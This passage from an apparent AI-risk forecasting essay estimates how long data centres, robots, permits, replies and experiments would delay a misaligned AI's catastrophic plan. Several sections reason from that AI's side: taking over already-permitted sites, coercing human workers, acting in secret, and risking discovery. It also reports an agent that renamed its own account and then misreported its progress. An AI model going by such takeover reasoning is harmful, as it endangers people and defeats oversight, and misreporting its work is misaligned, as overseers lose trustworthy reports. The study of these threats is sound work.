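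A large site can start operating before all its buildings are finished. At another Stargate site, in Shackelford County, Texas, construction began in the third quarter of 2025. The developer planned to hand over the first building in late 2026, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) projects that the last will be ready two years later. Once a building's roof is finished, Epoch AI's estimates allow another 150 days to fit out the interior, install the racks of computers and connect the network.

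Waiting for chips adds nothing to these times if the builder orders early enough. A builder who orders B300s on the first day of a two-year project will have them long before the building is ready. But if the builder waits to order until the roof is finished, the chips take 40 weeks (280 days) to come and arrive 130 days after the building is ready for them.

Construction times also leave out projects that never start. SynMax, a company that tracks construction by satellite, found nearly 600 projects, totalling over 30 gigawatts, with announced opening dates in 2026. By April it thought that about 200, totalling around 10 gigawatts, were likely to open that year. An announced opening date is therefore poor evidence of how long a new project would take.

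An AI system may not have to build anything, because companies are already adding capacity. Five of the seven Stargate sites, with a total of 8.1 gigawatts, should be complete in the last quarter of 2028. That is close to September 2028, when the faster trend reaches a 2,000-hour time horizon. A system that became capable then and had access to OpenAI's computers could benefit from three years of construction without having to wait for it.

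### Waiting for electricity and permits

In June 2026 the technology publication DIGITIMES identified power as the limit on new data centres. Connecting a data centre to the grid can take longer than building it. The construction software company Archdesk cites estimates from the property firm JLL that connecting a new 50-megawatt site takes about eight years in London and ten in Amsterdam. A site of that size is small by current standards, but either connection time is more than twice as long as the slowest gigawatt site in Epoch AI's records took to build.

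Texas has both a long queue and a dispute over permission. Its grid operator, ERCOT, had requests for 474 gigawatts of power, more than five times the grid's record demand. The chair of the state's utility commission expects that much of this demand will never arrive, and a new law makes applicants disclose duplicate requests elsewhere in Texas.

On 3 August 2026 Texas Governor Greg Abbott halted approvals until the state had audited every data centre that wanted a grid connection (Cobler, 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). ERCOT, the state's grid operator, then delayed its review of a first batch of requests (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). ERCOT's findings were due on 10 December, more than four months after the order.

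Some builders avoid the grid by generating their own electricity. At least three Stargate sites do this with gas plants, which probably saves time but costs more. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* notes that builders can put up gas plants fairly quickly. But gas plants need air pollution permits, and on 21 September Abbott told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing those as well. The agency resumed its reviews on 16 November, eight weeks later. The first permit appears to have gone to SpaceX, for a $24 billion project.

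The delay may not be over. According to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*, Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who promised to keep approvals paused until legislators pass new laws. However, environmental groups found that the agency was still approving some construction permits during the pause.

Better engineering can speed up the building of a data centre, but it can't get a governor to lift a pause on construction. A developer can move to a place with easier rules, but then has to start again on empty land. An AI system that is good at persuading officials might shorten the wait for a permit, and one that takes over a site that already has power and permits avoids the wait altogether.

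### When AI could do without people

Data centres also depend on people to run the power stations, repair the machines and make new chips. Cotra has proposed "self-sufficient AI" as a milestone for forecasters. AI would be self-sufficient if AI systems, together with the factories, mines, power plants and robots that support them, could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died.

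In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written about self-driving cars and delivery robots, disagree about when this could happen. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within 10 years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he gives a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

Cotra and Lee disagree first about why today's humanoid robots aren't very useful. Cotra thinks the main problem is the AI that controls them. If so, better AI could make the existing robot bodies useful, and companies already produce thousands or tens of thousands of these a year. Lee thinks the bodies also fall well short of human ones. The human hand has a great many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to pick up an object without crushing it, and a human body can keep working for decades.

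Remotely operated machines are some evidence for Cotra's view. Binder (2026) points out in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that people have used them to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and that surgeons now operate through them. People have also farmed and welded with artificial hands that consist of two hooks and have no sense of touch. This suggests that a capable controller can do a lot with poor hands, and Lee himself says that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could do most tasks if people redesigned the machines around them. But we can learn little from these examples about whether a robot can work for years without breaking down.

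Lee also draws on experience with simpler machines. Six years before the debate, he saw delivery robots at a university and wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. The company behind them has grown a great deal, but the robots are still not everywhere. He suspects that maintenance and low profits held them back, since they needed no major breakthrough in hardware. Waymo's driverless taxis work, but the company still needs years to build enough of them and get approval to run them. But a delivery robot with thin profit margins may be a poor comparison for machines that AI companies badly want. Cotra expects strong demand for anything that increases the supply of chips.

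### How long it takes to build enough robots

If factories make 10,000 usable robots a year and output grows at a steady rate, the doubling formula used earlier for task lengths and money gives these times.

| Yearly output to reach | Doublings | Years, doubling every year | Years, doubling every 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 6.6 | 6.6 | 3.3 |
| 10 million | 10.0 | 10.0 | 5.0 |
| 100 million | 13.3 | 13.3 | 6.6 |
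| 1 billion | 16.6 | 16.6 | 8.3 |

Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to go from a prototype with all the necessary human abilities to 100 million or a billion affordable robots, which is about what yearly doubling gives. He accepts that manufacturing growth is predictable once it has started, so he and Cotra disagree less about its speed than about whether it has started. Cotra is inclined to count the robots companies make today, while Lee would start counting only when someone has built a good enough robot.

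If robot production doubled every year, factories would be making about 10 million robots a year after a decade and would have made about 20 million in total. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI systems. Her forecast is barely possible at that growth rate if nearly all of those robots still work. Otherwise, it would require faster growth, fewer robots per AI system, or a different technology.

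The number of robots that factories have to make depends heavily on how long each one lasts. Keeping 100 million running takes 100 million new robots a year if each lasts a year, but 5.2 billion if each lasts a week, which is another 5.7 doublings. Lee worries about a robot that has to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow has worn out. Replacing the motor takes much less than replacing the robot, so the 5.2 billion figure is a worst case, but repairs also need parts and somebody to fit them. Lee concedes that frequent breakdowns would matter less if an AI system needed only a thousand robots, because it could keep repairing or replacing them.

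Lee expects the last few tasks to be the hardest to automate. A simple machine bolted to a factory floor, with a person carrying parts to it, can often do 90% of a job more cheaply than a humanoid robot, so companies have little reason to automate the rest. The remaining tasks are also scattered around the world. If one mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of its work, somebody has to be at that mine. Cotra asked whether a few thousand people might be enough to support millions of robots. Lee thought it would take far more, though he couldn't say whether it was millions or hundreds of millions.

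AI systems using robots to make chips would also need practical knowledge of the work. Lee imagines that everyone in the chip industry disappears but leaves behind the machines and textbooks. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because thousands of workers know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra argues that AI systems might already have this knowledge or replace it quickly. Companies could train them on the work because automating it is profitable, and more intelligent systems could learn by reading, experimenting and correcting their mistakes.

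Lee agrees that companies will try to automate the work, and admits that he doesn't know the chip industry well enough to have a strong view. His example is most convincing if the people disappear suddenly. If AI systems work alongside the experts for years first, they could learn much of what the experts know. But companies have less reason to teach AI systems the obscure jobs further up the supply chain, and Cotra is relying on general-purpose robots to do those jobs.

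Neither Cotra nor Lee has a count of the tasks that still need people. Cotra would like someone to map every step in the production of AI and record how many people each one requires. She says she would expect a longer wait if general-purpose robotics stagnated, while Lee would expect a shorter one if cheap, reliable humanoid robots appeared in large numbers.

### How fast machines could reproduce themselves

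If robots could do all physical work, they could build factories and more robots, which could then build still more. Forethought and others call this growth an industrial explosion. Binder, a researcher at the funding organisation Coefficient Giving, estimated its speed from US government tables of what 402 industries bought from one another in 2017. He calculated how fast these industries could grow if robots replaced their workers and they reinvested their output in more capacity. By his estimate, output would double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. If half the output went to people instead, output would double every 20 months.

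A single robot could pay for itself much sooner. In Binder's example, a $30,000 robot works around the clock in place of labour costing $30 an hour, so it saves its own price in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. Those savings would cover the price of a second robot, but making one also takes metal, electricity, computer chips and factory space. The yearly figure includes the time needed to expand all of these together.

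Even so, the first doubling would take longer than a year, because few autonomous robots exist today and the machine tools needed to make them are scarce. Binder expects overall production to take several years to double. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. Robot production would grow much faster, from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. Going from 10,000 a year to 10 million a year in four years, for example, would mean doubling about every five months.

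Binder's calculation assumes that AI can do the physical work, so it can't settle the disagreement between Cotra and Lee. He also considers the case where people still have to do one task in 20. Production could then grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because people could move to that task from all the others. If people had to do only 1% of tasks, which is Lee's figure, it could grow 100-fold. This is a good reason to think that rapid growth is possible while people are alive. But if an AI system had to survive without them, a single essential task that no robot can do could eventually stop production.

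Much faster estimates depend on new technology. Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill of Forethought describe an industrial explosion in three phases. AI systems first direct human workers, then machines build more machines without human help, and finally factories build things atom by atom. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, they also discuss the case for doubling times of a week. At that rate, going from 10,000 machines to 100 million would take about 13 weeks. Cotra imagines that microscopic machines similar to bacteria might eventually copy themselves within hours.

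Some bacteria divide in under an hour, so fast reproduction is physically possible. Nobody knows how to make machines that reproduce that fast and can also build computers. Most of the wait would therefore come before the first such machine existed. Cotra finds it hard to give this route a very low probability, because systems far more intelligent than people might discover the technology quickly. Lee thinks they would probably find something eventually, but that it could take decades.

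### Scenarios that keep human industry

Only some scenarios need self-sufficient AI. Cotra argues that AI systems would have to become self-sufficient before killing everyone, because otherwise they would destroy what keeps them running. Systems that don't need to survive can skip this wait, as in Byrnes's example of rebuilding industry. For systems that do, Cotra expects a short wait after they become capable. She doubts that regulation, habits or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years, since earlier AI systems would already have automated much of it. Lee's 10 to 20 years of robot production suggests a far longer wait.

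An AI system could take control much earlier if people kept doing the physical work. Lee thinks an AI system could in theory run a whole society through people who wear cameras and earpieces and follow its instructions. He expects this to be possible at least a decade before robots can replace those people affordably, though he doubts people would put up with it. Cotra focuses more on how many people the system would need. If it needed a few thousand workers or fewer, it might be able to rely on people who helped willingly or under threat.

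An AI system could reach the catastrophe threshold of 100 million deaths without causing extinction or taking control of the world. That number is a little over 1% of everyone alive, so most power stations and chip factories could still have their workers afterwards. The disaster might disrupt them badly, but by then the AI system would have completed its plan. If the system already has enough computing power, it does not need to wait for chips, data centres or robots.

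## Waiting for replies, approvals and experimental results

A plan that needs no new hardware can still stop until a supplier answers an email, a regulator makes a decision, or an experiment finishes. If a plan needs k exchanges in sequence and the average reply takes L days (L here is a delay, not a task length), the replies alone take k × L days.

Suppose a small manufacturer is looking for its first overseas distributor. Each negotiation takes ten exchanges, and each reply takes two days, so the manufacturer spends 20 days waiting. Writing the ten messages might take a person ten hours. An AI system that writes a hundred times faster would need six minutes, which saves less than half a day.

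Negotiating with many distributors at once saves much more time. If each negotiation takes 20 days and has a 5% chance of success, trying them one after another takes 20 attempts on average, or 400 days. Running a hundred at once gives a 99% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.994), but still takes 20 days. About five would succeed, and if reply times varied a lot, the quickest of these might finish in about 13 days. The 99% figure assumes that the attempts are independent, but spam filters might block all hundred messages if they were written in the same style.

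The manufacturer could also try to reduce the number of exchanges. If none of its ten questions depends on the answer to another, it can send them all in one message and have the answers in two days. Even questions that depend on each other can go together if the message includes the follow-up questions for every possible answer, like a form on which people who answer "no" skip to question 7. But for a sequence of ten yes-or-no questions, that can mean writing 1,023 different questions. An AI system could write them all in minutes, but few distributors would be willing to read them.

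### Many agents and one person

Parallel negotiations work because each distributor answers separately, but they help much less when every question goes to the same person. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) studies this with a mathematical model of several AI agents working for one human.

In the running example, each agent handles a purchase for a busy manager and lacks one piece of information, such as the longest acceptable delivery time. In each period the manager is available with probability a and can answer at most one question, so an answer takes 1/a periods on average. If only the manager knows the answers, n questions take n/a periods on average. With a hundred agents and a manager who is available half the time, the last answer arrives after an average of 200 periods.

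The agents have other things to do while they wait. They can work on parts of the task that don't depend on the answer, or search old records for it and withdraw the question if they find it. For an agent with no other work left, another search while the manager is away is worthwhile if

q × (v + d / a) > x

where q is the chance that the search succeeds, v is the cost of the manager's time to answer, d is the cost of each period of delay, and x is the cost of the search. Suppose the manager is available half the time, and an answer or a period of delay costs ten times as much as a search. The records have a 60% chance of containing the information, and each search has a 50% chance of finding it if it is there. The agent should then keep searching until five searches have failed.

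An agent with other work left should sometimes ask sooner, because it can do that work while waiting for a reply but not while searching. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, adding one unit of work changes the best first move from searching to asking, and the chance that the manager has to answer rises from 50% to 75%.

The best order for answering questions depends on the whole set. Suppose one purchase is urgent but its missing detail is probably in the records, while another is less urgent and its detail probably isn't. If these are the only two, the manager should answer the urgent question first. If there is also a third purchase whose detail only the manager knows, it can be better to answer the less urgent of the first two questions first and let the urgent purchase's agent search the records. That search will probably succeed, which lets the manager get to the third question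 sooner.

Wang and colleagues designed a method that estimates how much two tasks delay each other when they share a manager. In 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, its average penalty for delays, searches and interruptions was within 0.07% of the lowest possible. The penalty was 18% to 31% lower than under three simple rules for when to ask. In simulations with 48 tasks, it was 59% lower than under a rule of always asking and never searching.

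They then had GPT-6.1 Sol handle sets of four purchases, with a scripted manager. It extracted the prices, calculated the costs and chose the supplier correctly for all 640 purchases. Yet even with the new method, the average cost rose from 12.6 to 31.5 when the manager was available a quarter of the time instead of always. When searches were expensive, it rose from 13.4 to 40.3. Each condition had only ten sets of purchases and the costs varied widely, but a more accurate AI system wouldn't have helped, because this one made no mistakes.

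Real people often answer several questions in one sitting, so n/a may overestimate the wait. The agents in the model also never act on a guess. In practice, an agent can often assume the most likely answer, carry on, and redo the work if that answer was wrong. Redoing work takes a fast agent little time, unless it can't undo the step.

### What a better application can shorten

Rules often limit when people can give an approval, and some decisions come only on fixed dates. The United States elects a president every four years, the Texas legislature holds a regular session every two years, and most governments pass a budget once a year.

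Suppose a charity wants a grant that a government awards once a year. The application takes a person 60 days and an AI system 6. In most cases both would meet the same deadline, and the AI system would save no time. But if the charity starts between 6 and 60 days before the deadline, only the AI system finishes in time, and it saves a whole year. For a random starting date, the chance of this is 54 in 365, or 15%. The average saving is 54 days, the same as the reduction in working time, but any single application saves either a year or nothing. Officials can sometimes act between the fixed dates, for example when a governor calls a special session of the legislature.

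Other approvals have a minimum period. In the United States, a company must notify the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before testing a new medicine on people. The agency then has 30 days to object before the trial can go ahead, according to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by the US government's auditors. A good application might persuade the agency to clear the trial early, but it can't shorten a minimum period that exists to give the public time to object.

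The wait in a queue depends mostly on other applicants. If an office decides ten cases a week and 200 are ahead, the wait is 20 weeks. A better application doesn't move up the queue, but it is less likely to be returned for corrections. If the office returns 40% of applications and each one rejoins at the back, the average wait is 33 weeks, 13 more than for an application that is never returned. AI systems could also lengthen queues by making applications easier to write. Speculative applications can pile up quickly, as requests for grid connections in Texas have.

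### The Moderna vaccine

Developing Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine involved almost every kind of wait in this section. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January 2020, and Moderna finished designing the vaccine two days later, according to the fact-checking site Gigafact. The FDA authorised it on 18 December. Stephen Hoge, Moderna's president, gave Congress most of the other dates in *Testimony of Dr. Stephen Hoge* (2021).

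| Stage | Dates in 2020 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 11 January to 13 January | 2 |
| Making the first batch | 13 January to 7 February | 25 |
| Shipping it and preparing the first trial | 7 February to 16 March | 38 |
| Early trials, until the final trial began | 16 March to 27 July | 133 |
| Enrolling people in the final trial | 27 July to 23 October | 88 |
| Further observation, until Moderna applied | 23 October to 30 November | 38 |
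| FDA review | 30 November to 18 December | 18 |

Design took two of the 342 days. An AI system that designed the vaccine instantly would have brought the authorisation forward from 18 to 16 December. Designing it that quickly depended on earlier work. Moderna had been developing the technology since 2010 and working on coronavirus vaccines since 2015, so it already knew which protein to target. It had also made more than 100 batches of similar products for human trials in the two years before the pandemic.

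For part of the other 340 days, people were making the vaccine, recruiting volunteers, checking data and writing reports. AI systems could speed up some of that work. Faster recruitment would have saved some time, but less than the 88 days in the table, because observation had begun with the first volunteers in July.

Participants received two doses 28 days apart. According to the FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization (EUA) for an Unapproved Product Review Memorandum* (2020), the agency wanted a median of at least two months of follow-up after the last dose, which is about three months after the first dose for a typical participant. If all 30,000 people had received their first injection on 27 July, the trial would have met this standard in late October instead of late November.

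The trial also had to wait for infections. Its final analysis required 151 cases of COVID-19 that began at least 14 days after the second dose, so even the first volunteers couldn't contribute a case until September. The count rose from 95 on 7 November to 196 two weeks later because the epidemic was getting worse. A milder epidemic would have meant a longer wait. More volunteers would have produced cases sooner but wouldn't have shortened the two months of follow-up.

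Developing a vaccine can take ten years or longer, according to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2020), so 342 days was exceptionally fast. Emergency rules shortened the wait for safety data. An ordinary licence application typically includes at least six months of data after the last dose, but the FDA accepted two. If it had insisted on six, the authorisation would have come around April 2021.

Much of the remaining time saved came from spending money earlier and overlapping steps. Companies usually finish one trial phase before paying for the next, because that money is wasted if the vaccine fails. In 2020 they ran phases at the same time and began large-scale manufacturing before they knew whether the vaccines worked, with the government taking some of the financial risk. They also ran some animal studies alongside human trials. One company told GAO that it normally takes about six months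 to review phase 2 results before starting phase 3, but this time it took three weeks.

A factory making COVID-19 vaccines waited 4 to 12 weeks for supplies that had usually been ready to ship within a week, because every manufacturer wanted them at once.

Amodei's suggestion that two months would arguably have been enough conflicts with the follow-up rule. Four weeks between doses plus two months of observation is already longer than that, without counting the time to make the vaccine or review the results. Approval in two months would have required regulators to accept weaker evidence, or a different way of gathering evidence.

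### Results that take time to appear

The FDA had scientific reasons for the two months. Side effects of vaccination generally start within six weeks, and the agency wanted some evidence that protection would last. Many other experiments can't produce a result until something has grown, worn out or stayed healthy for long enough.

Running more trials at once saves time only if the researchers mainly need more observations. A company that runs 1,000 bearings for 1,000 hours collects a million hours of use in six weeks. If bearings fail at a steady rate, that is as informative as running one bearing after another for 114 years. But if they only start to fail after five years of use, the test will miss the problem.

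Parallel trials also protect against failure. The US government supported six COVID-19 vaccines based on three technologies. If each vaccine independently had a 50% chance of working, the chance that at least one would work would be 98%. The first to succeed would still need a full trial. By the end of January 2021, two of the six had authorisation and one had not started its final trial.

Better measurement can reveal a result earlier. If a battery loses 2% of its capacity each year, an instrument that can detect a 1% loss will show the decline after six months, while one that can detect a 0.1% loss will show it after 18 days. The engineer still has to assume that the battery will keep losing capacity at the same rate.

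Moderna had an early measurement of this kind. On 18 May, nine weeks after the first injection, it announced that its first eight trial participants had all produced antibodies that could block the virus. The efficacy result of the final trial came more than six months later. Scientists could have relied much more on the May result if they had already known what level of antibodies protects people. They needed trials that counted infections to learn that level, but developers of later vaccines could use the findings.

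Simulation also depends on earlier experiments. It can rule out bad designs before anyone builds them, and it can replace a test if people understand the system well enough to predict the result. One vaccine company had already done more than ten animal safety studies on its technology and decided it didn't need new ones for COVID-19. But nobody could have confidently simulated how long a new vaccine's protection would last, because nobody had yet been vaccinated for long.

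When each experiment depends on the last, the reply formula applies again, with L as the length of an experiment. A plant breeder who needs ten generations of wheat and grows one a year must wait ten years. A heated greenhouse that allows three generations a year reduces this to 40 months. An AI system might also be better at predicting which plants to keep, and so need fewer generations. But it can't select from the fourth generation before the third has produced seeds.

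### Scenarios that would not ask permission

Approvals could delay a catastrophe if the AI system gains power openly, by taking over government functions or building its own data centres, because it then needs laws, contracts and permits. It might have to wait for an election or a new budget, and officials could refuse. A system that acts in secret would not apply for permission, so including the usual approval times would make the estimated completion date too late.

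Ignoring the authorities may still save less time than it seems. The FDA's review took 18 of the vaccine's 342 days. A company that sold an untested vaccine in the spring of 2020 would have saved many more days, but it would have had no good evidence that the vaccine worked. An AI system with an untested plan would similarly have to choose between waiting for results and accepting a higher chance of failure. It might reasonably skip the test if it could try again after failing, but waiting would be more attractive if a failure would expose it.

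A system that breaks the law may still depend on law-abiding people and companies. Its bank might have to check a large payment, or its supplier might need an export licence. The system would have to wait for those approvals like any other customer, unless it found a supplier that already had them.

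## What can go wrong while an agent waits

Waiting delays a plan and also gives it more time to fail. The agent may lose track of what it was doing, somebody may discover the plan, or the operator may switch to a newer model. Two plans that need the same work can therefore have very different chances of success if one takes two years longer.

A simple model separates the risk that comes with work from the risk that comes with time:

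P = exp(−(a × W + b × C))

P is the chance that the plan succeeds, W is its working time in skilled-human hours, and C is its elapsed time in days. The hazard rates a and b are the chances of failure per hour of work and per calendar day, given that the plan hasn't failed yet. A faster agent reduces C but not W, because W is the number of hours a skilled person would need.

The model treats every failure as final, so a plan that allows retries would do better than the model predicts. It also assumes that the two risks are independent, although an agent that resumes after a long wait may make more mistakes in its work.

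### A half-life for AI agents

Ord (2025) proposed a way to estimate a in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* He suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. The agent's 50% time horizon, h, is then a half-life, and a = ln 2 / h. For example, an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

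This would make sense if a long task is a chain of smaller ones and the agent has to succeed at all of them. Ord found his curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own, with one adjustable number instead of two. Ord's curve implies that an agent's 80% horizon should be 32% as long as its 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was 15 minutes, about 25% of its 50% horizon of 59 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

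Ord's half-life is measured in human task time, so it doesn't count the four weeks that a passport office takes. To include the risk of failure during those weeks, a forecaster also needs b, the weekly failure rate. The table applies both rates to the earlier planning application, which takes 40 hours of work. It assumes a 2% chance of failure each week, a figure chosen only for illustration.

| 50% time horizon | Success, ignoring elapsed time | Success over 26 weeks | Success over 104 weeks |
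|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 18% | 10% | 2% |
| 64 hours | 65% | 38% | 8% |
| 160 hours | 84% | 50% | 10% |
| 1,600 hours | 98% | 58% | 12% |

Even an agent that never made a mistake in its work would succeed only 59% of the time over 26 weeks and 12% over 104 weeks. Waiting therefore accounts for more of the risk as agents improve. A week of waiting lowers the chance of success as much as 28 minutes of work for an agent with a 16-hour horizon, and as much as 58 hours of work for one with a 2,000-hour horizon.

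If the 26-week wait were counted as 1,000 hours of work, Ord's formula would give an agent with a 16-hour horizon less than one chance in a billion billion of succeeding.

### Whether the hazard is constant

Ord no longer thinks that a is constant. As Ord explained in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, a reanalysis of METR's data in early 2026 convinced him that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. The reanalysis used a Weibull curve, which for a task of length t can be written as

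P = exp(−ln 2 × (t / h)^k)

The hazard is constant if k is 1 and falls if k is below 1. Ord puts k at about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. If people and agents had the same 50% horizon, people would therefore do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

Alternatively, risk may not accumulate at all. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* compares a task's length to a chess player's rating, so a longer task is like a stronger opponent. If the agent's score is h and the task's is t, the agent's chance of success is h / (h + t), which is the simplified curve used in earlier sections.

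An agent with a 16-hour horizon has an 18% chance of completing the 40-hour application with a constant hazard, 30% with k = 0.6, and 29% with the rating formula. For a 2,000-hour task, the chance is practically zero with a constant hazard, about 1 in 285,000 with k = 0.6, and 0.8% with the rating formula. METR has no timed tasks near that length, so its data can't show which is right.

The evidence for a falling hazard is also weaker than it looks. Suppose an agent has a 50% risk of failure per hour on half of all tasks and a 5% risk on the other half. It would succeed at 72.5% of one-hour tasks and 33% of eight-hour tasks, with nearly all the eight-hour successes coming from the easier half. If every task carried the same 27.5% hourly risk, it would succeed at only 8% of eight-hour tasks. The hazard therefore seems to fall even though it is constant within every task. Ord mentioned this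 possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a time-horizon curve alone cannot rule out a hazard that rises during a task, but shows that repeated runs of the same task can help. If the hazard is constant, two runs of a one-hour task are as likely to both succeed as one run of a two-hour task is to succeed. The single task with the same chance of success as the two runs is longer than two hours if the hazard falls during a task, and shorter if it rises.

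When Zhao applied this to METR's runs, he found no clear sign of a falling hazard for any model. For the five strongest models in METR's older data, the results suggested a rising hazard. In the newer data, that result disappeared when he used only tasks that people had been timed on. His method also assumes that a long task is like a short one continued for longer, and that long tasks aren't inherently harder per hour. He couldn't check either assumption. For now, a constant hazard is a reasonable simplification for tasks near a model's time horizon, but it is unreliable for much longer ones.

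None of these curves can tell a forecaster how large b is, because METR's tasks include almost no waiting for people.

### How agents handle time

Part of b comes from the agent itself. To get through a long wait, it has to remember what it has done, notice how much time has passed, and resume at the right moment.

A language model has no internal clock. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) asked four models how long they would need for each of 68 tasks, such as writing code or a summary, and then timed them. GPT-5's typical estimate was about six times the actual time, and GPT-4o's was nearly four times. The estimates from two smaller open models had no clear relation to the actual times. In 11 pairs of tasks where the harder-looking task was quicker, GPT-5 correctly identified the slower task only twice.

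The models' estimates were no better after a task than before it. GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for tasks that had taken it 8. In six longer jobs that used tools, estimates made beforehand were wrong by a factor of 5 to 10, and GPT-4o afterwards estimated 30 seconds for work that had taken ten minutes. But these were older models, and Garikaparthi deliberately gave them no timing information.

Newer agents can check a clock. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (*AgentTime*, October 2026) tested three of them on 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks. They asked each agent to work on a task for a set period, from one minute to 60 hours, and tried three periods per task. They counted an agent as on time if it finished within 5% of the requested period.

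| Agent | Runs on time | Typical error | Increase in running time when asked for 16 times longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 1.2-fold | 12.1-fold |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 1.8-fold | 5.0-fold |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4% | 2.9-fold | 1.9-fold |

Fable 5.1 mostly took as long as the task needed, whatever the request. The difference between Fable 5.1 and Astra remained when the researchers swapped the software that runs each model, so it comes mainly from the models.

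In 14 of the 158 classifiable Astra runs, the agent appeared to finish and then put itself to sleep until the time was up. This was a failure in AgentTime because the agent had been told to keep working. But a plan that includes a wait requires an agent to pause until a chosen time, and Astra's results suggest that current agents can already do this over minutes or hours. However, only four of the 222 tasks had a requested time longer than 8.3 hours, and none required the agent to wait for something outside its control.

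The agents' accuracy depended on having a record of the time. When the researchers asked how long a finished run had taken, Sol's typical error was 7% with the full record. After they removed timestamps and similar clues, Sol's estimates were off by a factor of more than five, and Astra's and Fable 5.1's by a factor of about 2.6. Such records are easy to keep, and an ordinary scheduling program can wake an agent on a given date or when an email arrives. A poor sense of time is therefore unlikely to be a lasting obstacle.

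Knowing the date may not be enough, though. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite another test, TicToc, in which agents had to decide whether their information was too old to rely on. The agents often judged this badly even when they could see timestamps. After waiting several months, an agent might act on a price, a password or a person's job title that has since changed.

An agent may also be waiting for something that will never come. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some files were. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to somebody else. It then reported for 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply, until the run ended after 22 minutes. In a real company where replies normally took two days, the mistake might have gone unnoticed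 for several days.

The researchers examined 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents work together to see how such errors develop. The original error typically occurred 18% of the way through a run, long before it had any visible effect. In 72% of the runs, the agents had already received evidence that contradicted the error, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. Something flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but the response never fully removed the error.

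These percentages cover only failed runs, so they can't be used to estimate b. An AI model did the classification, and people have not yet checked it. The model placed the original error within one step of an earlier human judgement in 59% of the runs where the two could be compared. Even so, the findings suggest that many waits will start with an undetected error in the plan. The wait gives the agent time to check its work, but an agent that ignored contrary evidence while working may keep doing so.

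Saving the agent's memory before a wait solves only part of the problem. Returning the agent to its state just before the error would have fixed 35 of the 95 runs. In another 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the stopping rule, so the agent would have made the same error again. Wang, Wen and colleagues also cite research showing that a restored agent can repeat actions it had already completed, including payments.

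### Learning from slow results

An agent that handles waiting well may still be bad at plans whose results take months to appear, because its developers had few chances to train it on them. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on AI timelines, which Epoch AI has summarised, describes a related problem in terms of "effective horizon length". This is how much experience a model needs, on average, before its developers can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. Cotra measured it in subjective seconds, where one subjective second is the amount of thinking a person does in a second.

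In Cotra's estimate, the computation needed for training is

F × H × K × N^α

F is the computation the model uses per subjective second, H is the effective horizon length, and N is the number of parameters, the adjustable values in the model. K × N^α is the number of training examples it needs. Raising H from one second to a 167-hour working month would therefore multiply the training computation by about 600,000.

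Cotra's formula leaves out time when the model is waiting with nothing to process, because that time adds no subjective seconds. The developers still have to wait. If a task gives a result after an hour, they could in theory improve the model and try again thousands of times a year, but only twice a year if the result takes six months, however many copies they run.

Skills whose results take a long time to appear may therefore improve later than METR's software trend suggests. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* argues that companies can more easily train models on software tasks that are quick and easy to check, and that the models can keep trying until the work passes. Neither is possible when the only reliable check is an outcome a year away.

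The usual reply is that skills transfer from shorter tasks. A person who plans a five-year project for the first time has never seen the result of one, but has learned from many smaller projects and from reading about other people's. AI systems can learn from the same records, which include the results of projects that took years. Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) gives the possibility of training on short tasks as one reason for moving her forecast earlier, to a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and 60% by 2050.

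According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra's original report underestimated the yearly growth of effective computing power, which includes gains from better algorithms. AI could therefore arrive earlier than she forecast even if she was right about slow feedback, so progress since 2020 doesn't settle that argument.

Skills such as breaking a project into steps, writing clearly and keeping accounts probably transfer well, because an agent can practise them in an afternoon. The ability to judge which early signs predict a result months later is less certain to transfer. Records help with that only if they include the early signs as well as the outcome, and if the new situation resembles the old ones.

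### Discovery, better defences and newer models

The rest of b comes from events outside the agent. Small differences in the weekly risk have large effects over a long plan.

| Risk per week | Surviving 4 weeks | Surviving 26 weeks | Surviving 104 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 98% | 88% | 59% |
| 2% | 92% | 59% | 12% |
| 5% | 81% | 26% | 0.5% |

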